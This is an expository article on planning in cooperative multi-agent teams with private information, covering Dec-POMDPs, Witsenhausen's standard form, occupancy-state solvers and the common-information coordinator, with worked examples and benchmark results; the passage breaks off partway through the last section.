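# The common-information coordinator: turning team decisions with private information into one planner's problem

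## One payoff, different information: why ordinary planning fails

The common-information approach is a method for planning in teams whose members share one payoff but hold different information. It replaces the team with a single imagined planner, the coordinator, who sees only the information that all members share. The coordinator chooses a rule for each member rather than an action, and the member then applies that rule to its private information. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) gave the method a general form that covers several earlier special cases from control theory. The method also applies to a model of human–robot cooperation in which only the human knows the goal the robot should pursue.

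Problems of this kind, known as team or common-payoff problems, come up when agents can't communicate freely. *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) describes robots clearing rubbish from an office. One robot can carry a small bin alone, but a large bin takes more than one. Each robot knows its own battery level and has a noisy view of the bins nearby, and constant radio contact would waste energy and congest the office network. The robots share the goal of removing as much rubbish as possible, but none knows what the others have seen.

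### Planning for one agent

The simplest planning model is the Markov decision process (MDP). An agent sees the full state of the world, picks an action and receives a reward. The world then moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy assigns an action to each state, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

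Dynamic programming finds that policy by computing the value of each state, starting with the later parts of the problem. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a small example. An agent walks along a corridor of three cells. Each step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Reaching the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1, and each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth. If V is the value of the middle cell, then V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives about 0.976. The value of the left-hand cell is then about 0.857. To decide what to do in the left-hand cell, the agent needs only V, not the details of what might happen in the middle cell. Dynamic programming takes little computation because it breaks a problem about whole plans into small problems about single actions.

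Often the agent can't see the state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds observations, which are noisy or incomplete clues. The agent can then keep a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state given everything it has seen and done, and revise it by Bayes' rule after each step. If the old belief is b, and the agent takes action a and then observes o, the new belief in each state s′ is

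b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum gives the probability of each new state before the observation is taken into account. The factor in front weights each state by how likely the observation would be in it, and rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, a sensor that is correct 85% of the time reports which of two rooms holds an object. An agent that starts at 50:50 gives the left room a probability of 0.85 after one reading of "left" and about 0.97 after two.

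At that point the agent can discard the readings and keep only its belief. The belief is a sufficient statistic, which means it summarizes the past without losing anything useful for choosing what to do next. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs, a result that goes back to Karl Åström in 1965. Dynamic programming works again in principle, though it now has to cover a continuum of states.

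All this assumes a single agent with perfect recall, meaning one that never forgets what it has observed or done. Athans (1975), in *Survey of Decentralized Control Methods*, lists both conditions among the assumptions of classical control theory. Recall matters because the agent computes today's belief from yesterday's. Mahajan (2010), in *Role of information structures in decentralized decision making*, considers an agent that keeps only its latest reading and a small memory. Such an agent may forget some of what it knew yesterday, and then the step-by-step update fails, even when there are no other agents.

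### Adding a teammate

In a decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP), several agents act in a world with a hidden state. At each step, every agent picks an action, the combined actions affect the state, and each agent gets its own observation. All agents receive the same reward. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) stresses that each agent chooses alone, without seeing the full state or the others' observations. A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one policy per agent, each mapping that agent's own history to an action. Because the agents share one reward, their interests don't conflict and "best joint policy" has a clear meaning, though finding one can take an enormous amount of computation.

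Planning can fail when each agent plans from its own belief about the world, as a rescue problem from Garrido-Merchán shows. Two rescuers face two doors, left and right, and a victim is equally likely to be behind either. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is correct 80% of the time, then picks a door to enter. They score 10 if both enter the victim's door, −10 if both enter the empty one, and −20 if they split up.

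Suppose the first rescuer's signal points left, so that she believes with probability 0.8 that the victim is there. If her teammate follows his own signal, she should go left, which scores −0.4 on average, compared with −13.6 for going right. But if he always takes the right-hand door, whatever his signal, she should go right, which scores −6 on average, compared with a certain −20 for going left. Her belief about the victim is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine her best action. She needs a joint belief about the victim's location and her teammate's signal, plus the rule that turns his signal into a move.

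Whether a rescuer's signal is useful at all depends on the teammate's rule. Each rescuer has four rules (follow the signal, do the opposite, always left, always right), and Garrido-Merchán checks all sixteen pairs. With a penalty of 20 for splitting up, the team does best by ignoring the signals and agreeing on a fixed door, for an average payoff of 0. With a penalty of 2, the best pair has both rescuers following their signals, for an average of 5.36. A planner who saw both signals and could direct both rescuers would average 6 with either penalty.

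The problem gets worse over many steps, because the teammate's next action depends on everything he has seen so far, and he faces the same puzzle about her. As Mahajan describes it, agent 1 forms a belief about the state and about agent 2's past observations and actions, and agent 2 does the same about agent 1. To predict agent 2, agent 1 then needs a belief about agent 2's belief, which is partly a belief about agent 1. Mahajan calls this "second-guessing". According to Garrido-Merchán, no finite summary closes this hierarchy of beliefs in general. Oliehoek (2013), in *Sufficient Plan-Time Statistics for Decentralized POMDPs*, concludes that the agents have no sufficient statistic available while they are acting, so they have to act on their histories of observations.

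If agent 1 knew the teammate's fixed policy, it would face an ordinary POMDP, with the teammate's history as part of the hidden state, and could update its belief by Bayes' rule. But the planner has to choose the teammate's policy too. Mahajan and Mannan (2014), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, trace the success of single-agent planning to a property they call strategy independence. Given the agent's belief, the expected reward from an action and a given future plan doesn't depend on the policy the agent followed earlier. This lets dynamic programming choose one action at a time. In the preprint of the same survey, Mahajan and Mannan (2013) note that the property fails for a team member, whose expected future reward depends on both past and future strategies, so the problem no longer splits into separate choices of single actions.

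### Improving one agent at a time

One response is to optimize one agent's policy at a time. With every other policy fixed, an agent with perfect recall faces a single-agent problem that dynamic programming can handle. The method gives that agent its best reply, does the same for each other agent in turn, and repeats the cycle until no agent can improve the payoff by changing its policy alone. The economists Roy Radner and Jacob Marschak developed this method, called person-by-person optimization, for teams in the 1960s and early 1970s. It stops at a Nash equilibrium of a game in which everyone has the same payoff.

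No step in this procedure can lower the team's expected reward. It can still stop in a bad place, and hidden information isn't even necessary for that. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, use a table of shared rewards like this one:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 2 | −10 |
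| **Agent 1 plays B** | −10 | 6 |

The team does best when both agents play B. But suppose the search starts from a guess that each agent plays A with probability 0.9. Against that guess, agent 1 expects 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 from A and −0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = −8.4 from B, so it chooses A. Agent 2 then chooses A too, because A now gives 2 and B gives −10. Neither agent can gain by switching alone, so the search ends with a payoff of 2. If the starting probability is 0.1 instead, the same procedure ends with a payoff of 6. When agent 1 moves first, the search ends at 2 whenever agent 2's starting probability of A is above 4/7.

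There is no limit to how much a team can lose this way. Garrido-Merchán proves this using a payoff table with 0 for one matching pair, K for the other and a penalty for any mismatch. The pair worth 0 is stable however large K is. A best joint policy is always person-by-person optimal, because if one agent could gain by changing alone, the whole team would gain, and the policy wouldn't have been best.

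Sinha and colleagues try to avoid the problem by making the early rounds of the search risk-seeking, so that the 6 in the table gets more weight than its small probability warrants. In their example, the search then reaches 6 from both starting points. The risk-seeking rounds are meant to find a better starting point, and the method still guarantees only a local optimum.

Person-by-person reasoning has a second, probably more dependable use. Nayyar and colleagues explain that when an agent's best reply has the same form whatever the others do, the search for a globally best joint policy can safely be limited to policies of that form. Mahajan, Martins and colleagues (2012), in *Information Structures in Optimal Decentralized Control*, give the example of two sensors testing a hypothesis, where each extra measurement adds to the team's cost. Whatever the other sensor's policy, each sensor can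 summarize its readings as its own probability that the hypothesis is true. In some teams, a person-by-person optimal policy is also globally optimal. Radner showed this for teams in which no agent's action affects what another observes, provided the cost is smooth and strictly convex in the actions. That convexity is usually lost when agents can signal, that is, act to change what a teammate knows. More recently, *Private and Common Information States in Decentralized Parallel Dynamic Programming* (2026) bases its dynamic programs for delayed information sharing on person-by-person optimality.

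### The flag game

Signaling is easiest to follow in a game small enough to work through by hand, such as the flag game, invented here for illustration. A number θ is either 0 or 1. The human sees θ and the robot doesn't, but both know the probability b that θ = 1, and each knows that the other knows it. The human moves first and either works, which earns 1, or raises a flag, which earns nothing. The robot sees her action and guesses θ, earning 10 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Their shared payoff is the total of what they earn. When θ is 0, for example, the payoff is 11 if the human works and the robot guesses 0, but 10 if she raises the flag and the robot makes the same guess.

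A rule for the human says what to do for each value of θ, so she has four:

| Human's rule | If θ = 0 | If θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always work | work | work |
| Always flag | flag | flag |
| Flag on 1 | work | flag |
| Flag on 0 | flag | work |

A reply rule for the robot says what to guess after each thing it might see, which again makes four:

| Robot's reply rule | After work | After a flag |
|---|---|---|
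| Always guess 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always guess 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flag means 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flag means 0 | 1 | 0 |

Pairing them gives 16 joint policies, and later sections solve the game. It already contains the difficulty of the rescue problem. Working earns more immediately than flagging, so the only reason to flag is to tell the robot something, and what a flag tells it depends on the human's rule. After seeing a flag, the robot should guess 1 if her rule is to flag on 1, and 0 if her rule is to flag on 0. If she always flags, the robot learns nothing and still has only b to go on. The human, in turn, can't tell whether a flag is worth the 1 unit of payoff she gives up until she knows how the robot will interpret it.

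## A planner who sees nothing: Witsenhausen's standard form and occupancy states

In the flag game, a planner could fix both players' rules before chance picks θ. This planner knows the payoffs and the probability that θ = 1, but sees nothing that the human or the robot will see. With b = 0.4, the sixteen joint policies have these expected payoffs:

| Human's rule | Always guess 0 | Always guess 1 | Flag means 1 | Flag means 0 |
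|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always work | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Always flag | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Flag on 1 | 6.6 | 4.6 | **10.6** | 0.6 |
| Flag on 0 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 10.4 |

In the best pair, the human flags on 1 and the robot takes a flag to mean 1. The robot is then always correct, which earns 10, and the human works with probability 0.6, which adds 0.6 on average.

Longer problems have too many joint policies to list, so the planner needs to choose rules one step at a time, by dynamic programming. The planner can do this, though the team members couldn't, because it is a single agent with perfect recall. Beyond the description of the problem, it knows only which rules it has already chosen, and it remembers all of them even when the team members forget what they knew.

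Hans Witsenhausen, a control theorist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, gave this idea a general form in 1973. Forty years later, computer scientists working on Dec-POMDPs arrived at much the same construction and used it to build solvers.

### The designer's approach

Mahajan's notes *Designer's Approach* (2024) introduce the idea with an agent that has no memory. At each step the agent gets an observation y of the state s and chooses its action from y alone, using a decision rule d. Because the agent lacks perfect recall, Mahajan plans as the system's designer, who picks every rule before the system starts.

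The designer works with a distribution μ(s, y), the probability that the world will be in state s while the agent sees y. Once the designer has picked d, the next distribution follows:

μ′(s′, y′) = P(y′ | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, d(y)) μ(s, y),

where the sum runs over all s and y. This looks like the belief update for a POMDP, but the designer has no observation to condition on, so there is nothing to rescale. The distribution μ is unconditional, a forecast made before the system starts. It also changes deterministically: μ and d together fix μ′ exactly, however noisy the world is. And the update is linear, which means that mixing two distributions and then updating gives the same result as updating each one and then mixing.

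The expected reward from one step is R(μ, d) = Σ μ(s, y) r(s, d(y)), where r is the reward for an action in a state. The Bellman equation is then

V_t(μ) = max over d of [ R(μ, d) + V_{t+1}(μ′) ],

with V = 0 after the last step. (Mahajan writes it with costs and a minimum.)

Solving this equation gives a rule for every possible distribution, a mapping that Mahajan calls a meta-policy. To find the rules the agent will use, the designer starts from the initial distribution, looks up its rule, computes the next distribution, and repeats until the final step. The agent receives the list of rules and never needs to know μ.

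The same method works when the problem never ends and later rewards count for less. The meta-policy can then stay fixed over time, but the agent's rules may still have to change. Suppose the state alternates between A and B, starting at A, and an agent that sees nothing earns 1 for naming the current state. The best meta-policy is to always name the more likely state, which produces the rules "A", "B", "A", "B" and so on.

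To extend the approach to a team, Mahajan gives each agent a finite memory. The designer's distribution is then over the state of the world and every agent's memory, and the designer chooses how each agent acts and updates its memory.

### Witsenhausen's standard form

Witsenhausen's version makes fewer assumptions about the problem. Yüksel (2020), in *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control*, restates it in modern notation. Each action belongs to a separate decision maker who acts only once, so a person who acts five times counts as five decision makers. They act in an order known in advance. All the randomness comes at the start, in a single draw ω that covers the initial state and every later disturbance. What decision maker t observes, y_t, depends only on ω and the actions before t. The standard form has four parts:

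- **State:** the probability distribution π_t of ω and the actions before t.
- **Control:** a decision rule γ_t, which turns y_t into an action u_t.
- **Transition:** the new action joins the list. With ω already drawn, nothing else is random, so π_t and γ_t determine π_{t+1}.
- **Cost:** a single cost c(ω, u₁, …, u_N) at the end, which the team wants to keep low on average.

In the flag game, ω is θ. If the human's rule is to flag when θ = 1, the distribution before the robot moves puts probability 0.4 on (θ = 1, flag) and 0.6 on (θ = 0, work).

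Witsenhausen's own theorem gives a necessary condition for a joint policy to be optimal. Each state that could follow decision t has an expected cost if everyone after t keeps to the policy. The rule γ_t must minimize the average of these costs under the state distribution that the earlier rules produce. This is the person-by-person condition, which inferior policies can also meet. In the flag game with b = 0.4, three pairs meet it. The best pair is worth 10.6. The reverse code, in which the human flags on 0 and the robot takes a flag to mean 0, is worth 10.4. In the third pair, worth 7, the human always works and the robot always guesses 0. This pair meets the condition because flagging would cost the human 1 without changing the robot's guess, and the robot has no signal to use.

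Yüksel shows that backward induction turns the standard form into a full dynamic program. The planner solves the last decision for every distribution that could precede it, not only for the one that the optimal earlier rules would produce, and then moves back one decision at a time. In the flag game, the planner finds the robot's best reply to each of the human's rules. The resulting totals, including the human's own earnings, are 7 for always working, 6 for always flagging, 10.6 for flagging on 1 and 10.4 for flagging on 0. The planner therefore picks flagging on 1, which rules out the two inferior pairs.

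Witsenhausen left open whether this recursion is well defined in general and whether an optimal policy exists. With finitely many actions and observations, the recursion is well defined. With continuous ones, the minimum at some step might be too irregular a function to have a well-defined expected value, which the preceding step needs. Yüksel fixes this with a modified state, which contains the observations so far and only the part of ω that affects the cost directly. He also allows randomized rules, but warns that if the planner lets the agents' actions depend on each other in ways their information doesn't permit, the calculated cost can be lower than any real team could achieve.

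### Sandell's finite-memory version

Sandell (1974), in *Control of Finite-State, Finite-Memory Stochastic Systems*, a doctoral thesis at MIT with Witsenhausen as one of its readers, made every set finite. The system moves according to

x(t) = f_t(x(t−1), u(t), q(t)),

where u is the control input and q is random noise. A control law γ_t assigns an input to each state x(t−1), but the designer may choose only from a set of admissible laws. This restriction can represent limited information. If a controller can't distinguish two states, the admissible laws are those that give it the same input in both. Whatever the controllers remember can form part of x.

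If p(x) is the probability of state x before a step, the probability afterwards is

p′(x′) = Σₓ p(x) × P(f_t(x, γ_t(x), q) = x′).

The designer now has a deterministic control problem whose state is a list of probabilities. Sandell derived a necessary condition for optimality from it and showed that a stronger form of the condition is also sufficient when there are no signaling strategies. The flag game shows why signaling matters. The pair worth 7 passes a test that changes one rule at a time, because a useful signal requires both players to change together.

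Sandell also derived dynamic programming equations for finite and infinite horizons, and extended Edward Sondik's recent algorithm for POMDPs. One of his infinite-horizon examples has an optimal sequence of control laws that keeps changing, as in the A–B example above. In another application, to hypothesis testing with a single bit of memory, he obtained strategies that he describes as non-obvious but intuitively desirable.

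### Occupancy states

In a Dec-POMDP, agents usually act on their full histories, so the planner's distribution has to cover those histories. Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues (2013) call such a distribution an occupancy state in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*. Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues (2016) give the full proofs in a longer article with the same title.

The occupancy state ξ_t(s, h) is the probability that, at step t, the world is in state s and the agents have joint history h, which contains every agent's past actions and observations. This probability is conditional on the starting distribution and all the rules chosen so far. At each step the planner picks a joint decision rule d, which must be separable, meaning each agent's action depends only on that agent's own part of h. Without this requirement, the planner could pick a rule that requires an agent to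 use information it doesn't have.

Suppose the joint rule d assigns the joint action a to history h, and the agents then observe z. The history grows to (h, a, z), and its new probability is

ξ_{t+1}(s′, (h, a, z)) = Σₛ ξ_t(s, h) × P(s′, z | s, a).

Histories that contain any other action after h get probability 0. The expected reward and the Bellman equation are

R(ξ, d) = Σ ξ(s, h) r(s, d(h)),

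V_t(ξ) = max over d of [ R(ξ, d) + V_{t+1}(ξ′) ],

where ξ′ is the next occupancy state and V is again 0 after the last step.

A standard test problem shows how to compute an occupancy state. Two agents stand before two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other, each arrangement equally likely. An agent that listens hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. If both listen once, the event "tiger on the left, and both heard it there" has probability 0.5 × 0.85² ≈ 0.361, and "tiger on the left, and both heard it on the right" has probability 0.5 × 0.15² ≈ 0.011. The other probabilities in the occupancy state are calculated the same way.

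The planner can now compare rules for the second step. Listening together costs 2. If both agents open a door, they score 20 if it is the treasure door, −50 if it is the tiger's door and −100 if they choose different doors. Suppose each opens the door away from the sound. They are both right with probability 0.7225, both wrong with probability 0.0225 and split with probability 0.255, so the expected reward is

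0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 100 ≈ −12.2.

Listening again is better, since the agents get the best two-step total, −4, by listening twice. An agent that considered only its own belief would see an 85% chance of picking the right door. The planner also sees the 25.5% chance that the agents would pick different doors, because the occupancy state covers both agents' observations.

Dibangoye and colleagues prove that solving this Markov decision process also solves the Dec-POMDP. Earlier search methods used the whole list of past joint rules as the planner's state, which is sufficient because the list is all the planner knows. The proof shows by backward induction that ξ can replace the list. After the last step, the value is zero under either description of the past. If the two values agree at step t + 1, they also agree at step t, because the list affects the expected reward and the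 next occupancy state only through ξ, so both Bellman equations maximize the same expression. The optimal value is therefore the same, and the optimal sequence of rules is an optimal joint policy for the original team. Garrido-Merchán classes this as an exact reduction rather than a resemblance between two models. He adds that it is a tool for planning, because computing ξ requires the transition and observation probabilities, which an agent learning from experience may not have.

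In the flag game, the human's private information at the start is θ itself, and the starting distribution gives 0.6 to θ = 0 and 0.4 to θ = 1. Under the rule "flag on 1", the occupancy state before the robot moves is

ξ(1, flag) = 0.4 and ξ(0, work) = 0.6,

with probability 0 for the other two combinations. This is the same distribution that Witsenhausen's form gave. It doesn't change when the human raises the flag, because the planner finished its work before the game began. The robot sees the flag, applies the rule "flag means 1" and guesses 1. It doesn't need ξ to do so.

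*ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2024) stresses that players generally have no access to the occupancy state ξ while they play, so they can't use it as a running summary. The planner's task is therefore open-loop control, in which the controller commits to everything without feedback. The occupancy state replaces the past only for the planner, and each agent still acts on its own history.

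### Why the value function is convex

Dynamic programming over distributions faces a continuum of possible states, so a solver needs some way to carry over what it learns at one ξ to others. The shape of the optimal value function provides one. Suppose the planner has fixed the whole joint policy from step t onward, and let β(s, h) be the expected total reward from that point if the world is in state s and the joint history is h. The expected payoff at ξ is then Σ ξ(s, h) β(s, h), a weighted average and therefore linear in ξ. The planner can pick the best policy for each ξ, so the optimal value is the highest of these linear functions:

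V_t(ξ) = max over β of Σ ξ(s, h) β(s, h).

With a finite horizon and finitely many actions and observations, there are finitely many policies to consider. A maximum of finitely many linear functions is piecewise linear and convex: its graph consists of flat pieces, and it never rises above the straight line between two of its points. The proof by Dibangoye and colleagues builds these functions backwards. If β′ is one of the functions for the next step, then each joint rule d gives

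β(s, h) = r(s, d(h)) + Σ P(s′, z | s, d(h)) × β′(s′, (h, d(h), z)),

with the sum over next states s′ and joint observations z.

For the robot's move in the flag game, the four reply rules give four linear functions. "Flag means 1", for example, is worth 10 × [ξ(0, work) + ξ(1, flag)]. The highest of the four is

V(ξ) = 10 × { max[ξ(0, work), ξ(1, work)] + max[ξ(0, flag), ξ(1, flag)] }.

Under either "flag on 1" or "flag on 0", V is 10, because the robot can always tell what θ is. Suppose instead that the human secretly tosses a coin to decide between the two rules. The occupancy state is then halfway between the two, with 0.3 on each combination that has θ = 0 and 0.2 on each that has θ = 1. The robot still sees either work or a flag, but it learns nothing about θ from which one it sees, so V falls to 10 × (0.3 + 0.3) = 6. Convexity means that a hidden mixture of two rules can't be worth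 more to the robot than the average of their values, and it may be worth much less. This fits a more general fact that Dibangoye and colleagues use, that some deterministic joint policy is at least as good as any randomized one.

### Searching between two bounds

Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), a POMDP method that Trey Smith and Reid Simmons published in 2004, uses this shape to keep a lower and an upper bound on the optimal value. The lower bound is the highest of the linear functions found so far. It is valid because each function is at most the value that some policy achieves. The upper bound is built from particular distributions, each with a number known to be at least the optimal value there. By convexity, the optimal value at any mixture of those distributions is at most the same mixture of those numbers.

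Dibangoye and colleagues adapt the method to occupancy states. Starting from the initial occupancy state, the search chooses the joint rule that looks best under the upper bound, computes the next occupancy state, and repeats this until the last step. It then updates the bounds on the way back. Each joint rule leads to only one next occupancy state, so the search does not have to choose which observation to follow, as it would in an ordinary POMDP, where each one leads to a different belief. The search repeats these forward and backward passes until the two bounds at the initial occupancy state are equal, or as close as the user requires.

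The search solves the flag game in two passes. Suppose the initial upper bound is the payoff of a planner who could see θ, which allows 10 for the robot's guess whatever the human does. Always working then looks best, at 1 + 10 = 11. The search tries that rule, but the robot can get only 6 on average, so the estimate falls to 1 + 6 = 7. "Flag on 1" now looks best, at 0.6 + 10 = 10.6. The robot can get 10 under this rule, so the lower bound also becomes 10.6 and the search stops. It never computes the robot's reply to the human's other two rules, because even a perfect guess couldn't raise them above 10.4.

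Occupancy states have an entry for every combination of world state and joint history, so they soon become very large. Dibangoye and colleagues' main solver, feature-based HSVI, shrinks them in two ways. It merges two of an agent's histories if they imply the same probabilities for the world and for the other agents' histories. In the tiger problem, if both agents have only listened, hearing the tiger on the left and then on the right is equivalent to hearing it on the right and then on the left. The solver then tries to keep only the last k steps of each history, starting with k = 0 and increasing k until the shortened version loses nothing.

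The 2013 paper also bounds the loss in payoff when a compression discards relevant information. The loss is at most T × D × (highest reward − lowest reward), where T is the number of steps and D is the total probability, summed over the steps, that must be moved to turn the exact occupancy states into the approximate ones.

Dibangoye and colleagues tested the solver on five standard two-agent problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. These are the longest horizons they report:

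| Problem | World states | Horizon | Most steps of history kept | Seconds | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 10 | 3 | 65.57 | 15.184 |
| Recycling robots | 4 | 100 | 1 | 2.93 | 308.78 |
| Small grid | 16 | 9 | 4 | 71.38 | 5.9878 |
| Box-pushing | 100 | 10 | 3 | 168.5 | 220.45 |
| Mars rovers | 256 | 10 | 3 | 62.7 | 26.31 |

They report that no earlier exact solver had reached these horizons. The timings for the older solvers came from different machines, but the authors expected this to change the results by only a small constant factor. Much of the success probably comes from how little history the agents need, as shown in the history column. In the recycling problem, each robot needs to remember only one step, so the compressed problem stays small even over 100 steps. The method is unlikely to do this well when agents need to remember a long past.

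### What the later work added

Mahajan remarks in *Designer’s Approach* that Dibangoye and colleagues rediscovered Witsenhausen's standard form. This is right about the basic construction, since in both cases the planner sees nothing, its state is an unconditional distribution, its control is a decision rule and its transition is deterministic. Sandell's model is an even closer match. If his x consists of the world state and the joint history, and only separable joint rules are allowed, then a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is a special case of his problem and his distribution over x is the occupancy state. The growing histories fit because Sandell allows the set of states to change from step to step.

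| | Witsenhausen, 1973 | Sandell, 1974 | Dibangoye and colleagues, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the distribution covers** | All randomness and the actions so far | A finite state, including memory | World state and joint history |
| **What the planner chooses** | One decision maker's rule | An admissible control law | A separable joint rule |
| **Payoff** | One cost at the end | A cost at each step and at the end | A reward at each step |
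| **Main result** | A necessary condition | Dynamic programs and numerical methods | A convex value function and a solver tested on benchmarks |

The 2013 paper cites neither Witsenhausen nor Sandell, so the overlap looks like an independent rediscovery. Still, it weakens the paper's claim that POMDP methods could now be applied directly to Dec-POMDPs for the first time. In 1974, before the name Dec-POMDP existed, Sandell had already extended Sondik's POMDP algorithm to a class of problems that includes finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs.

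Witsenhausen and Sandell showed that the planner's problem could be written down and, in small cases, solved. Dibangoye and colleagues later made the approach more practical by finding a way to compress histories without losing the optimum. They combined it with a modern search method and solved problems with hundreds of world states.

*Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (Dibangoye, Amato and Doniec, 2012) was also a forerunner of the idea, and a more recent one. It covers teams in which each agent's transitions and observations are independent of the others'. For those teams, the planner needs only a distribution over world states and can ignore histories.

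Oliehoek reached a closely related result at the same 2013 conference. The best later rules depend on the earlier ones, but he showed that a planner can choose them using a sufficient statistic instead of the whole past joint policy. He extended the result to teams whose members share their information after a delay of k steps. His statistic covers world states and observation histories but leaves out past actions. This loses no information when the rules are deterministic, because the rules and observations together determine which actions the agents took. Oliehoek used the statistic to prune the search in an existing method. According to Dibangoye and colleagues, he didn't show that the value function is piecewise linear and convex, the property their own solver depends on.

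Escudie and colleagues have since applied the occupancy state to two-player zero-sum games. The planner's maximum over joint rules becomes a maximum over one player's rules and a minimum over the other's. The value function no longer has the simple convex shape it has for teams, and their solver uses a more complicated description of it.

### Choosing one agent's rule at a time

In Witsenhausen's form the planner picks one decision maker's rule at a time, whereas the 2013 solver picks a joint rule for the whole team at each step. More recent work returns to picking the rules one at a time. Mahajan's notes include a version of this, and Peralez, Delage and colleagues develop it into a theory and a solver in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024). The agents still act simultaneously, even though the planner picks their rules in sequence.

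Person-by-person search could get stuck at a payoff of 2 in the previous section's table of shared rewards. A sequential planner avoids this because it values each of agent 1's choices by the best payoff agent 2 can then reach. Choosing A first leads to 2 and choosing B first leads to 6, so the planner chooses B. This replaces one maximum over pairs of choices with two nested maxima, which must give the same answer.

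The planner needs a new occupancy state between the two choices to record the action agent 1 is about to take. Agent 2 can't see this action, so agent 2's rule still depends only on agent 2's history. Peralez and colleagues prove that these intermediate states are sufficient for planning and that the value function over them is again piecewise linear and convex.

Choosing one agent's rule at a time makes it easier for the planner to find a good rule. When the planner chooses rules for two agents together, the best action for agent 1 after one history depends on what agent 2 will do after every history that could occur alongside it. The planner then has to compare whole joint rules, or use integer programming to avoid some of the comparisons. When the planner is choosing only agent 1's rule, and a linear function gives the value of what comes next, it can pick the best action after each of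 agent 1's histories separately. The time for one such update grows polynomially with the size of the occupancy state and the number of linear functions, whereas the time for a joint update grows doubly exponentially in the worst case. However, the plan is longer, with one planning step for every agent at each real step, and the occupancy states still grow quickly with the horizon.

Peralez and colleagues compared the two approaches by running the same learning algorithm, oSARSA, in a sequential and a joint version. Each run had an hour on a single processor core, and they report the best of three attempts. For two agents and a horizon of 100, the expected payoffs were as follows:

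| Problem | Sequential | Joint | Feature-based HSVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 170.91 | 169.30 | 170.90 |
| Recycling robots | 308.79 | 308.79 | 308.78 |
| Small grid | 78.37 | 78.31 | 75.92 |
| 3 × 3 grid | 94.35 | Out of time | 94.24 |
| Box-pushing | 2,366.21 | 1,895.16 | Not available |
| Mars rovers | 255.18 | Out of time | 249.92 |
| Broadcast channel | 90.76 | 90.76 | 90.76 |

The sequential version never does worse than the joint version, but in most of these problems it does only slightly better. The exception is box-pushing, where its payoff is about 25% higher. The difference is clearer with larger teams. With seven recycling robots, the joint version ran out of time even at a horizon of 2, while the sequential version produced a policy worth 185.50 at a horizon of 10. Two learning methods without the same guarantees, advantage actor-critic and independent Q-learning, also finished,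 but their policies were worth only 85.07 and 91.07.

Some of the published values can't be optimal. For box-pushing with a horizon of 10, Dibangoye and colleagues reported 220.45 in 2013 as within 0.01 of the optimum, but Peralez and colleagues list 223.74 for the same solver and 224.26 for their own. The two papers' values agree at that horizon on the tiger, recycling and Mars problems, so different benchmark rules probably don't explain the gap, though they could.

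The tiger results for five agents have a similar problem. The sequential solver found a plan worth 3.84 over 4 steps, but its plan for 8 steps was worth −5.43. Playing the 4-step plan twice would have been worth 7.68. Listening leaves the tiger where it is and opening a door places it at random, so if the agents ignore what they heard earlier, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door when the second round begins. The two-agent results from 2013 show this kind of repetition. The optimal payoff for 9 steps, 15.572, is one and a half times the payoff for 6 steps, 10.381. Peralez and colleagues guarantee that their algorithm gets close to the optimum if it runs long enough, but an hour was evidently too short for five agents.

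## A planner who sees what everyone sees: the common-information coordinator

A planner who sees nothing has to fix every rule before the game begins. Much of what the agents see during the game is private, but some of it is shared. In the flag game, both players see whether the human raises the flag. Robots in the same office may hear the same announcement. A planner who also saw these shared events could wait for them before choosing the next rules.

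Mahajan and Mannan explain why such a planner should see only what all the agents see. For a single dynamic program to guide the whole team while it acts, every agent must be able to look up the program's current state, so the state can depend only on information that every agent has. For each state, the program must specify functions that turn private information into actions, because if it specified the actions directly, the agents would ignore their private information, which generally lowers the payoff. These functions are called prescriptions, and the imagined planner who chooses them is the coordinator.

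*Common Information based Approximate State Representations in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the real decision is which prescription to choose, and that this choice depends only on common information. Applying the prescription afterwards only requires looking up an answer.

### Why 32 evaluations can replace 256

Nayyar and colleagues start with a team that acts only once. Two agents see the same public signal, and each also sees a private signal. Each then picks an action, and the team's cost depends on both actions and a hidden state. Every signal and action is either 0 or 1.

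Each agent can see four combinations of public and private signals. A full rule assigns one of two actions to each combination, so each agent has 2⁴ = 16 possible rules and the team has 16 × 16 = 256 possible pairs of rules. A brute-force search evaluates all 256 pairs.

The coordinator sees the public signal before choosing, so a prescription has to cover only the two values of the private signal. Each agent therefore has 2² = 4 prescriptions, and the team has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. The coordinator evaluates 16 pairs for a public signal of 0 and another 16 for a public signal of 1, for a total of 32.

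The two searches can be separate because the expected cost is a sum:

P(signal is 0) × (expected cost if it is 0) + P(signal is 1) × (expected cost if it is 1).

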